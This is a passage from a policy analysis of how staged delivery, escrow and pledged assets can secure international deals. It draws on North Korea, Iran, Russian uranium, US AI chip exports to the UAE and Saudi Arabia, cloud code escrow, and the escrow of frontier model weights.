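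Shorter stages shorten the difficult period. If the same deal runs in sixteen quarterly stages, with a gain of 0.25 and a prepayment of 0.3 in each, the supplier has 0.46 to lose when two quarters remain and 0.24 when one remains. The prepayment is safe through the fourteenth delivery, so the parties need special terms for the last six months rather than the last two years. But each stage also requires an inspection and a shipment, and it gives the side that controls the next release another chance to ask for better terms.

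An open-ended deal has no final year, so the supplier always has 4 to lose and a yearly prepayment of 1.2 stays safe. This holds even if both sides think the deal may lapse for ordinary reasons, as long as the yearly chance of that is below about 32%. A deal that might end in any year can therefore support a larger prepayment than one that will certainly last four years and then stop.

Paying at the moment of delivery is hard when the parties are on different continents, so a third party often has to hold the money until the chips arrive. Some of the supplier's duties also continue after the last shipment. A buyer that still needs software updates and repairs in year six is at risk if the supplier stops providing them after the final payment, so the agreement should price that support separately and have the buyer pay for it as it arrives.

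### Steps that nobody can take back

Some concessions can only accumulate, unlike a prepayment, which can shrink from one year to the next. A buyer can't easily reinstall a rival's equipment after scrapping it, and a supplier cannot recall chips. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyzes the case where neither side can ever reduce its level of cooperation. One of its examples is disarmament, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed.

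When contributions are irreversible, neither party can take back what it has already given, which protects the other. But the only way to punish a cheat is then to stop giving more. Each party must therefore always have something left to give, so they cannot move to full cooperation immediately.

In one of their examples, a cooperation level of c lowers the provider's payoff by c²/2 and raises its partner's by c. The best level for both is 1, where each gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per period. If the steps were reversible, two parties with a δ of 0.8 could go straight to 1, because a cheat would gain an extra 0.5 once and then lose 0.5 in every later period, a loss worth 2 today. If the steps are irreversible, a party that stays at zero while its partner jumps to 1 gets 1 in every period, twice what it would get by cooperating.

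The best they can do instead is increase cooperation gradually. Both parties start at 0.40, and each later level is 0.4 plus 0.625 times the square of the previous level, which gives 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. They reach about 0.69 in the tenth period and approach 0.8 but never reach it. Near full cooperation, another step adds very little to the joint gain, but a party that skips it still saves the step's full cost.

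By contrast, when costs and benefits stay proportional, the parties can approach full cooperation in steps that shrink at a constant rate, if δ is larger than the ratio of the giver's cost to the partner's benefit. If the cost is half the benefit and δ is 0.8, they cover 37.5% of the distance to full cooperation in the first step and 61% after two steps. If δ were 0.5 or lower, they would not cooperate at all.

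Lockwood and Thomas also found that a little reversibility helps cooperation. It makes cheating easier, but it also lets the other party punish a cheat by withdrawing, and the stronger punishment outweighs the easier cheating. This is a reason to put reversible steps first in a compute agreement. A supplier can begin with access to a model, then add computing time in its own data centres, and ship chips only after those have worked. If it hands over model weights at all, it should do so last, because the buyer can copy them. The buyer can admit inspectors and pause its orders from a rival supplier before it removes the rival's equipment. G42 instead took its costly step early, when it gave up its Huawei partnerships.

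This model assumes that both parties weigh their gains and losses, but an erratic supplier can withdraw a reversible concession for reasons its partner could not have foreseen. In June 2026, foreign customers lost AI model access, the most reversible concession, in a single evening. A buyer should treat model access, the first stage, as a trial and not run essential services on it. After a successful trial, the buyer is safer with chips in its own building, but each shipment increases the supplier's risk that chips will be diverted. Shipments therefore have to be small enough that the buyer would lose more by forfeiting future ones than it could gain by reselling the chips it holds.

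### Fuel oil for a reactor freeze

The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea shows how a staged exchange can fail. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, which included a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and two larger reactors under construction. In return, it was to get two light-water reactors by 2003, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a design less suited to making weapons material. Until the first one was running, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the schedule was 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 tons each year after that.

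On paper the order of steps was sensible, because the steps that were hardest to undo came late and each side's depended on the other's. North Korea had to satisfy international inspectors when a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete but "before delivery of key nuclear components", according to the text in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* explains that North Korea's spent fuel would leave the country as those components arrived, and that it would dismantle the frozen plants before the second reactor was finished.

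The oil arrived irregularly. The United States, Japan and South Korea had set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to carry out the deal, and it depended on contributions. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), testimony by the US Congress's audit office, KEDO often lacked the money to buy oil in the first three years. A statement in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 105-652* put deliveries at 152,000 tons partway through a year in which KEDO owed 500,000, with $47 million of debt from earlier years. North Korea had meanwhile begun maintenance work on its reprocessing plant, which the speaker attributed to the delay. By the end of July 1999, KEDO had delivered 1.9 million tons, close to the roughly 2 million that the schedule implied, but North Korea could not rely on any one instalment.

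The original exchange was about reactors and oil, but the United States also added conditions about missiles. From 1998, Congress let money go to KEDO only after the president certified progress in both nuclear and missile talks (Manyin and Nikitin 2009, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*). The United States spent a total of $403.7 million through KEDO, only on oil and administration.

The reactors were a much larger commitment. Nuclear Engineering International reported a budget of $4.6 billion, of which South Korea was to pay 70% and Japan $1 billion. KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002, when the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008. Two months later the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which would break the North's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. John Bolton, then a senior State Department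 official, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for" to break up the agreement.

The agreement collapsed within weeks. By its own account, KEDO decided in November 2002 to stop oil deliveries starting in December. North Korea then announced that it would restart its frozen plants, expelled the inspectors at the end of December and declared its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003 and cancelled them on 31 May 2006.

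For eight years the oil shipments had limited what the United States stood to lose, since each was in return for only a few more months of the freeze. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, concluded that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003, although an estimate that high depends on how many reactors it would have completed. But small instalments also made the deal easy to leave. Stopping the oil saved Washington money, and North Korea could restart a frozen reactor far more easily than it could have rebuilt a dismantled one. The spent fuel, enough for several weapons, had never left the country.

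The reactors could not be divided in the same way, because a half-built reactor generates no electricity. After years of construction, North Korea had received nothing of use from the largest item in the bargain, and South Korea bore the risk of the whole project. Kerr reports in *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* that when the project ended, KEDO's board left Seoul to cover the cost of liquidation. The state-owned Korea Electric Power got the equipment outside North Korea, and a State Department official thought Pyongyang would probably neither return nor pay for the equipment inside.

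### Frozen funds and weapons uranium

The interim nuclear deal that Iran signed with six powers in November 2013 used shorter stages. Over six months from 20 January 2014, Iran got access to $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue that sanctions had frozen abroad. The money came in eight instalments of $450 million or $550 million, with the last due on the final day. Two instalments depended on inspectors confirming that Iran had diluted agreed amounts of its most highly enriched uranium. The parties extended the arrangement twice, with further payments of about $700 million a month, until they reached the broader 2015 deal.

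Inspectors could measure what Iran had done, and either side would have noticed a missed payment or a missed dilution within weeks. The powers also paid with Iran's own money and kept most of it frozen, so Iran always had much more to gain by staying. But the deal ran for only about a year and a half, and the same governments stayed in office in Washington and Tehran, so drafters can learn little from it about whether the method survives a change of government.

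The American purchase of Russian weapons uranium survived several disputes between the two countries. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 weapons, in a deal the two sides first valued at around $12 billion. Russian plants diluted the uranium into reactor fuel, and an American company bought it and sold it to power stations. Russia interrupted deliveries in 1998 in a dispute over payment for part of the material. Congress provided $325 million, and the two countries settled the dispute the next year. Shipments continued through the Kosovo war and Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, and the last one arrived in December 2013.

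Each shipment of uranium gave Russia money and American power stations fuel, whether or not another followed, whereas the North Korean reactors would have been useful only once they were finished. The fuel sales also paid for most of the programme, so Congress did not have to vote again for each instalment. Russia also took its irreversible step in portions as small as the American payments.

The uranium deal also had a known last delivery, which should have been the most dangerous one according to the table above. But the parties settled accounts shipment by shipment, so neither had much to seize at the end, and in 2011 the Russian exporter had signed a contract to keep selling ordinary reactor fuel to the same company. The comparison with North Korea is limited, because Russia in the 1990s badly needed cash and already had thousands of warheads to spare. North Korea was trading away the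 only route to a bomb that it admitted to having, so better instalments might not have changed its decision.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed a framework for cooperation on AI. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes its centrepiece as a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is developing the campus's first large part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American companies. In return, the UAE promised matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

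An exchange of chips for matching dollars could be staged by making each licence wait for the corresponding investment. The US government has confirmed the promise to invest, but its public documents on the deal set no ratio of chips to dollars and no dates for the money. If officials did pace licences against investment, they did so in individual decisions that the UAE could not hold them to. Like North Korea with its oil, the UAE would have been unable to tell in advance what would release the next instalment.

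In at least one clear tranche, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 in November 2025. Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, plans to install about 27,000 Nvidia processors in up to 84 megawatts of capacity. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would need roughly 110 megawatts, about a tenth of the Stargate cluster. Washington had therefore risked only a small part of the project, and G42 was still waiting for most of its chips.

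The war with Iran changed the terms of the UAE's access to American AI chips. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years, and they approached the White House directly after the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. On 10 July the Commerce Department raised the UAE's export status and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), gave Emirati support for American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", as a reason. It also cited the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion and noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment promise.

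The law firm Squire Patton Boggs stresses in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the rule widens exceptions to the licence requirements, although many news reports described it as licence-free trade for the UAE. The list of recipients in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) is short.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips from 10 July 2026 |
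|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027, unless Commerce acts |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX, an Emirati investor in AI | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and everyone else | Licence needed, unless Commerce adds them to the list |

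The date in the second row comes with a condition. G42 reportedly plans to become an American company with mostly American owners, and if it and Core42 have not done so by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their status. This is in effect a single 270-day tranche with no limit on the number of chips. A supplier trying to cap its exposure would have set a limit as well as a date, because the chips will stay in Abu Dhabi even if the approval expires. G42 also gets the chips before it changes its ownership, which is the step that would be hard for it to reverse.

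The matching investment works only partly as a hostage, or pledged asset. American law reaches the data centres that the UAE pays for in the United States, so the Emirati government would have more to lose if it let chips leak to China. But the published terms don't provide for any forfeiture, and Washington would need separate legal grounds to seize or freeze the assets. According to the rule, Emirati investment in the United States is worth over $1 trillion, so the new money adds comparatively little to what the UAE already had at risk there.

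The investment also does little to make Washington more reliable. If the United States stopped the chip shipments, it would still have the data centres on its soil, while the UAE would go without the chips it had invested to get. The UAE can hold back only investment it has not yet made, so it would be better protected if it paid in small amounts as chips arrived.

Ending the individual licences removed Washington's most precise control, the power to decide on each shipment, but left it several broader ones. Commerce can let G42's approval lapse in April or take other recipients off the list. The law exempts such rules from advance notice and public comment, so a reversal could come as quickly as the current rule, which took effect four days before its formal publication. Restrictions on particular uses and users still apply, American export officers work in the UAE, and every data centre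 there will need newer chips within a few years. This leverage may be enough with a partner that weighs the consequences of its actions. It is less useful for small violations, since delisting the UAE's main AI company over a few hundred missing chips is the kind of large threat that Schelling thought hard to believe.

Opinions differ on what the UAE had earned. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner over Iran did not show that the UAE could "keep a data center secure". Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of Congress, said the deal "smells like" an illegal pay-to-play scheme, citing financial ties between President Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, said the decision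 reflected confidence in the country's export controls (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*).

Sobolik's objection points to a weakness in the bargain's design. The UAE had already given its military help in 2026, or would give it only while the conflict lasted, and that help does not show Washington whether the chips are secure. A condition tied to inspections would have tested the behaviour that matters for the next shipment. The UAE's position may also be weaker than it looks, because it gained its status by being useful in a war and may lose support when the war ends.

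Saudi Arabia still faces tighter limits. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain, the same ceiling as for G42. That was less than 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips that Humain said the same day it planned to buy. The July change did not extend to Saudi Arabia, and Humain's latest plan with Nvidia starts in the last quarter of 2026 and leaves large-scale deployment until mid-2027. If Washington cut off supply now, it would have fewer chips at risk in Saudi Arabia than G42 could accumulate by April without licences, and Humain would have committed less to buildings it could not fill.

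Staged delivery leaves the Saudi buyer uncertain about each further approval. After the upheaval at Nvidia in November, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, and lawmakers were trying to attach them to the annual defence bill. Any of these bills could add a new condition to the next Saudi tranche, as Congress did with oil deliveries to North Korea.

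## Escrow of money, chips, code and model weights

In these staged deals, the party that owed the next instalment also held it, so it could add a condition or keep the asset. In escrow, that party, the depositor, gives the asset to a third party, the holder, in advance. The holder passes it to the beneficiary if an agreed event occurs and otherwise returns it.

Software companies and their customers have used escrow for decades. The company deposits its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, with a specialist firm. If the company goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product, the firm gives the code to the customer, who can hire someone else to keep the program running. Careful customers also pay the firm to build the program from the deposit, because the company can leave out a file without anyone noticing until the customer needs it.

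Drafters using escrow for chips or models have to decide what goes into the deposit, who holds it, which event releases it, who certifies that event, and whose law can reach the holder. The last point matters much more when a government may interrupt supply than it does between two companies in the same country, because a state with power over the holder's staff, bank accounts or licences can order it not to release the deposit.

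It is hard to choose a release event that is both quick to certify and fair. Anyone can check whether a buyer has had no access for seven days, but a buyer that lost access for reselling chips would pass that test too. If the agreement excludes suspensions the buyer caused, someone has to judge fault, which takes time. The June 2026 suspension lasted 18 days, so a panel with a month to decide would have released nothing before access returned. Drafters can instead split the release, giving the buyer something small and recoverable, such as a few weeks of computing time, as soon as access stops, and the rest once the panel has ruled.

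### Money

Trade economists have studied a similar problem. When a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) breaks its commitments, the injured country may retaliate with tariffs. *Tariff retaliation versus financial compensation in the enforcement of international trade agreements* (Limão and Saggi, 2006) compares tariffs with fines. Fines compensate the injured country more efficiently, but they work only if the offender pays. If only the threat of tariffs makes it pay, fines produce no more cooperation than tariffs alone. A bond avoids this problem because a country hands over the money before any breach.

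The benefit depends on who holds the bond and how strong each side is. In the journal version of the paper, Limão and Saggi (2008) found that when two equal countries exchange bonds, the bonds enforce an agreement no better than retaliatory tariffs. In the notional chip deal, this could happen if the supplier and the buyer each deposited $3 billion with the other. A party that broke the deal would lose its own deposit but could keep the other's, so it would come out even.

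A bond held by a third party helps most when the injured country cannot retaliate effectively. A small country that raises tariffs barely affects a large one's exports and mainly makes imports more expensive for its own people. Limão and Saggi concluded in 2006 that bonds held by a third party would strengthen such a country's negotiating position. A small state that buys AI chips has a similar weakness, because if it refuses to buy them, the supplier can sell them to someone else.

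In *Size Inequality, Coordination Externalities and International Trade Agreements*, Limao and Saggi (2011) found that exchanging bonds before trade begins makes outcomes more efficient and more equal, while relying on fines alone does not. Combining bonds with fines brings similar improvements even if small countries cannot afford to post a bond. A rich supplier state could therefore post a bond while a poorer buyer only accepts liability for fines. These results are theoretical, and WTO members still rely on tariffs.

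The deposit must be larger if the supplier has to wait years to get it back. In a shock year the notional supplier breaks the deal unless it would forfeit at least 3. Suppose it deposits 3 and the holder returns the money after five years with 4% annual interest. The deposit will have grown to 3.65, but a supplier with a δ of 0.8 values that at 3.65 × 0.8⁵ = 1.2 today, so it would lose only 1.2 by breaking the deal now. To put 3 at risk, it would have to deposit about 7.5, and few finance ministries would lock up that much for a deal that earns 1 a year. The δ describes the officials who decide, some of whom will have left office in five years, though a treasury that can borrow at 4% might not mind the wait.

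A deposit that large would also tempt the buyer, because receiving more than 5 of the 7.5 would make a break worth more to it than continuing the agreement. The agreement should therefore give the buyer between 1.5 and 5 and send the rest to a fund that neither side controls.

### A holder under pressure

A deposit is also only as reliable as the party holding it. In September 2023, the United States and Iran each freed five prisoners in an exchange. As part of the deal, the United States let South Korean banks send $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue to accounts in Qatar, where Iran could spend it only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, under the US Treasury's supervision. Three weeks after the exchange, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. Within days, the deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, told members of Congress that the United States and Qatar had agreed not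 to let Iran draw on the money for the time being.

Iran had already done its part and could not undo it. Qatar had little reason to defy Washington, because it hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East and its banks need access to the dollar system. American officials could reply that Iran had been promised supervised purchases rather than cash, and that it still owned the money. But the arrangement failed as escrow because an American ally held the funds and the US Treasury supervised the payments.

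In late June 2026, after the United States and Iran reached an interim deal to end their war, Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian said that $6 billion of the $12 billion in Iranian assets in Qatar would return to Iran, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran's president says USD 6 billion in frozen assets in Qatar* (2026). American officials said that no frozen Iranian assets had been released so far, according to Subash's *Iran claims $6 Billion of frozen resources to be released from Qatar* (2026). The Hitavada's *$6 bn in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026) suggests that Pezeshkian's remark was aimed at selling the deal to the Iranian public. His remark is therefore weak evidence that a payment was close.

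The United States and Iran had used escrow successfully in January 1981. Iran was holding 52 Americans from the embassy in Tehran, the United States had frozen Iranian assets, and neither trusted the other enough to go first. The United States moved about $8 billion to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. When Algeria certified that the Americans had left Iran, the Bank of England released the money. About $2.9 billion went to Iran, and the rest repaid or secured Iran's debts to banks.

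Algeria had to certify only one public event. In Qatar, the Treasury could block purchases for as long as the money lasted, so the US government had many chances to change its mind. One part of the 1981 settlement also lasted for years, and it held up less well. The two governments put $1 billion in an account in the Netherlands to pay Americans who won claims against Iran, and Iran agreed to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iran stopped topping it up in the 1990s, after the account had paid out well over $1 billion.

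A deposit deters less if the parties doubt that its holder will resist pressure. If the hypothetical supplier sees an even chance that the holder would give in, a deposit worth 3 counts for only 1.5, and the supplier breaks the deal in a shock year. A buyer with the same doubt also counts on only 1.5, but that is just enough to keep it from cheating. Splitting the money between two holders helps only if no single state can put pressure on both. Most dollar payments clear through American banks, so a deposit meant to bind Washington would be safer in another currency.

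### Reactor fuel and reserves of compute

India lost its American supplier of nuclear fuel despite having a contract. Under a 30-year agreement signed in 1963, the United States supplied two reactors at Tarapur and promised all the enriched uranium they would need, while India promised to run them on American fuel. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a different reactor that contained American heavy water. In 1978 the United States passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required buyers of American nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear plants to international inspectors. India had accepted inspections at Tarapur, which was all the 1963 agreement required, but refused them elsewhere.

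In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two shipments of fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear plant. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate let the 38 tons of fuel go by 48 votes to 46. Two years later the US and India agreed that France would supply Tarapur instead. Although the US had a serious reason for its new law, India had a serious complaint about applying it to an old contract. Buyers of American AI chips could also have new US laws applied to their existing contracts.

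The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has since set up a fuel bank to protect countries from this kind of interruption. It opened in October 2019 at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for about three years. Donors, including the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates and the investor Warren Buffett, gave $150 million to buy the fuel and run the bank for about twenty years. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia and China.

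A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it can't get fuel on the market or from another state. It pays the market price in advance, and the IAEA uses the money to restock. The agency's director general decides on each request using criteria the board set beforehand, so no supplier can veto an individual sale. In the bank's first five years, no country drew on it.

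However, only countries that have opened all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors qualify. India would have failed that test in 1978, as it failed the American one. The bank protects a country whose supplier changes its mind, but not one that rejects a condition the suppliers and the IAEA share. A compute reserve would have the same limit if it copied the supplier state's list of forbidden customers.

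Britain proposed a remedy that doesn't require a fuel reserve. Under its Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which the IAEA's board approved in 2011, a supplier state promises in advance not to stop its companies from exporting enriched uranium if the IAEA finds that the buyer meets the conditions. For compute, the supplier state could issue an export licence at signing, to take effect when a certifier declares an unjustified interruption. Because the US Commerce Department can revoke any licence without notice, the promise would still need to be backed by a forfeitable deposit or some other penalty.

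Storing chips works much less well than storing fuel. Uranium can sit in steel cylinders for decades and still run a reactor, but a chip with a useful life of six years loses half of that life after three years in a warehouse. A chip with a useful life of three years would have none left. A chip bank could replace a third of its stock every year to keep it fresh, but it would be selling unused hardware. The computing time that the chips could have supplied while in storage would also be lost.

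A better reserve would be chips already in use. An operator in a third country would rent computing time at a discount to customers who accept that they may lose it at a day's notice. Power companies make similar deals with factories that agree to switch off when electricity is short. If a certifier declared an interruption, the operator would transfer those customers' capacity to the buyer state.

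If the buyer needs 5,000 chips for essential services and the interruptible customers want a 20% discount, keeping the reserve costs about as much as renting 1,000 chips all year. The buyer would also need up-to-date copies of its data and software at the site to use the chips.

Few countries could host such a reserve. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) put the United States' share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, leaving roughly 5% for everyone else. An operator in a country with a smaller share would probably use American chips, so American law could still apply there, as the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access already does for some customers.

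The reserve also depends on the supplier state for replacement chips. A supplier that wants to weaken it can refuse to license the next generation of chips and wait, a tactic that would not work against a uranium reserve. The reserve can therefore carry a buyer through an interruption of months, perhaps a year or two, but not through a lasting break. Because the supplier has nothing of its own at risk, the reserve deters a cut-off only by making it less painful for the buyer, and so less useful for extracting concessions.

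### Copies of source code

Cloud companies have come closest to using escrow as protection against a government order. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government's order to stop its cloud operations in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. It also said that if a court required it to suspend services, European partners would keep them running. Microsoft said it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use them.

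The Stack noted that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did not specify which code he meant. The announcement also named no independent holder. If Microsoft controls the repository, an American order could forbid it to release the code, so keeping the code in Switzerland would add little protection. A Swiss holder would be harder for the United States to compel, but Switzerland's embargo law lets its government adopt sanctions imposed by its most important trading partners, according to *Switzerland*, a client alert from the law firm Baker McKenzie. Switzerland is unlikely to adopt American sanctions against European governments, although an order against a single company or official might be harder for it to refuse.

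Timing may be a bigger problem. According to Fortune, Smith said the arrangements would start "if we ever find ourselves losing" in court. That works if a judge pauses the order while the case continues, but in June 2026 Anthropic had to comply with an order the same evening. If a cloud company obeyed first and sued afterwards, its customers would not get the code until the company had lost the case.

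Later in 2025 Microsoft was still telling Swiss customers that it "will store" the copies. The plan became more concrete in November 2025, when Microsoft signed an agreement with Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that is building a cloud for the German public sector on Microsoft's technology. The agreement is meant to keep services going if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* describes it as a memorandum of understanding that gives Delos the right to use the Microsoft code it needs in an emergency.

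In April 2026, Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel reviewed the company's progress in *One year on*. They reported that the duty to contest shutdown orders was now binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. They described the Delos partnership but did not mention the Swiss repository, so it remains unclear whether the repository exists in working form.

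Code is of little use without people who can run it. Delos opened operations centres near Gütersloh in September 2025 and near Leipzig in January 2026, and was preparing its data centres for service, according to BTW Media. That gives it trained staff and machines before any crisis, which a Swiss archive alone would not. But cloud software needs constant security fixes, and a copy that stops receiving them becomes less safe over time. Delos and Bleu, a French cloud built on the same Microsoft technology, have also agreed to help each other in a crisis. Arvato Systems, which helps operate Delos, said the practical value of this cooperation would become clear only once the partners had worked out how to organise it.

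Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, chose a different holder for its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026.

| | Microsoft and Delos | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator can use | The Microsoft cloud code it needs | A replica of the source code needed to maintain the service |
| Who the operator is | A subsidiary of SAP | Amazon employees who live in the European Union |
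| When | A non-European government restricts Microsoft's services to particular European customers | "Exceptional circumstances" |

Amazon designed this cloud to run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world, and TechInformed reported that use of the code is subject to a condition. The managing directors of the German companies that run the cloud must act in the interests of the German parent company, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This arrangement is quicker than a release from escrow because the staff who would need the code already run the service. But Amazon owns those companies and has to obey American orders. After the launch, a critic quoted by InfoQ (2026) asked what would prevent a remote "kill switch" if Amazon's headquarters or the US government ordered a shutdown, and whether the software relied on licences or updates that someone outside the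 European Union could revoke. The German managing directors might refuse such an order, but nobody has tested whether they would.

The events that trigger a code deposit's release determine whom it protects. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored service within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The Delos agreement applies only when a non-European government restricts service to European customers, so it would not help a company in Nayara's position.

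### Model weights

Depositing a frontier model would follow the same pattern, but much more could go wrong. An agreement could arrange it in roughly these steps.

1. At signing, the supplier state licenses the deposit and, separately, a later release to the buyer.
2. The developer encrypts the weights together with the software that runs them and the filters that screen requests, and delivers the file to the holder.
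3. The holder runs the deposited model on an isolated computer and compares its answers with those of the live service, so that the developer cannot deposit a weaker model.
4. Several parties each keep a part of the decryption key, and no single one can open the file.
5. The developer replaces the deposit whenever it releases a new model.
6. If the buyer loses access for an agreed number of days, a certifier checks that the buyer did not cause the interruption.
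7. The key holders unlock the file, and either the holder runs the model for the buyer or the buyer receives the weights.

The delivery itself is feasible, since OpenAI has done something similar. According to the blog post *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative and armed guards carried the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked briefcases in May 2025. The laboratory's supercomputer had no connection to outside networks, so OpenAI could not send the file electronically. In that case, however, the recipient was the supplier's own government.

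Deposited weights go out of date quickly. In the same example, OpenAI released o3's successor, GPT-5, in August 2025, three months after the trip to Los Alamos. A yearly deposit would often be one or two generations old when the buyer needed it. Because some developers publish their weights, an old deposit may be no better than a model the buyer could have downloaded for free. Frequent replacement solves this, but the holder has to test each new deposit, and a thief could intercept each delivery.

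The risk of theft is probably developers' strongest reason to refuse to put model weights in escrow. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. A holder with deposits from several developers would be among the most attractive targets for espionage, and the developers would have to trust its security as much as their own.

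Running the stolen or released file takes far more equipment. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of that model would need eight of them. If an eight-chip server could answer 200 people at once, a government with 100,000 simultaneous users would need 4,000 chips. A buyer that rented all its computing from the country that cut off the model would have the weights but nowhere to run them. An escrow of weights would help such a buyer only if it also had a reserve of compute.

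Export law is a harder obstacle than any of these practical problems. A release from escrow to a foreign buyer is the kind of transfer that the Commerce Department's June order restricted, and Commerce can still write another such letter. But under American rules, sending properly encrypted software or technology abroad generally does not count as an export, provided that nobody stores it in certain countries or hands over the means to decrypt it. A developer could therefore place an encrypted file, without the key, in the buyer's country years before any dispute.

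The key would then become the thing to control, because giving a foreign buyer the key needs the same authorisation as giving it the contents. If all the key holders are outside the United States, Washington cannot easily stop them from using it, so it would probably forbid the deposit. If some are American, those holders will obey an order not to cooperate. Only a release that the supplier state approved in advance, and would lose something by blocking, seems likely to avoid both problems.

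Weights also make a poor penalty, because the loss falls on the wrong party. If the June suspension had triggered a release, Anthropic would have lost control of its most valuable asset because of a decision by the Commerce Department. Commerce might have hesitated if it feared that the weights would spread, but a department that believes a model is dangerous is just as likely to seize or block the deposit before any release. Escrow works better against a developer's own failures, such as bankruptcy or a refusal to honour the contract, because the developer then loses its own deposit.

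A buyer might also gain by provoking a suspension if that released the weights to it, since a permanent copy of a frontier model could be worth more than years of paid access. It is safer if the escrow holder keeps the weights and runs the model for the buyer until the developer restores service. The buyer then gets only the access it had already paid for, and the holder can end the arrangement by switching off the server. Processors that keep weights sealed even from the machine's owner might one day allow the same arrangement in the buyer's own data centre.

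No government, company or research group appears to have published a plan to deposit a frontier model's weights with a third party for release to a foreign buyer, though the June suspension has increased demand for some guarantee of access. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main reaction abroad as concern about American power over access, more than about the model's dangerous capabilities. The closest published proposals don't involve handing over the frontier model. Chatham House, a British think tank, advises middle powers to offer AI companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute, but a company's government can override that guarantee.

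*Position* (2025), a policy paper, proposes requiring developers to release small "analog" versions of their frontier models after a delay, so that outsiders can do safety research. It would cap the released models at a small fraction of the original's size. A buyer could run one on modest hardware and never lose access to it, but it would be much less capable than the original.

Uppsala University (2026) considers a multinational partnership that would develop its own models, guarantee its members access to them and give members a say in how they are trained and controlled. If the members agreed to keep copies of the weights in more than one country, they would not need an outside party to hold the weights. They would still need to train a model worth having, and they would probably have to buy most of the chips from American companies.

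## Hostages and pledged assets

Escrow keeps an asset out of both parties' hands. In an older arrangement, one party hands the other something it badly wants back and forfeits it by breaking the deal. The asset used to be a person. In 1526 the Habsburg emperor Charles V freed his captive, King Francis I of France, in return for a promise to give up Burgundy. Francis left his two eldest sons in Spain as security, then repudiated the treaty once home. Charles did not get Burgundy, but he held the boys until 1530, when France paid two million gold crowns for them. European states had mostly given up the practice by 1748, though two British noblemen went to France that year as hostages until Britain returned Cape Breton Island.

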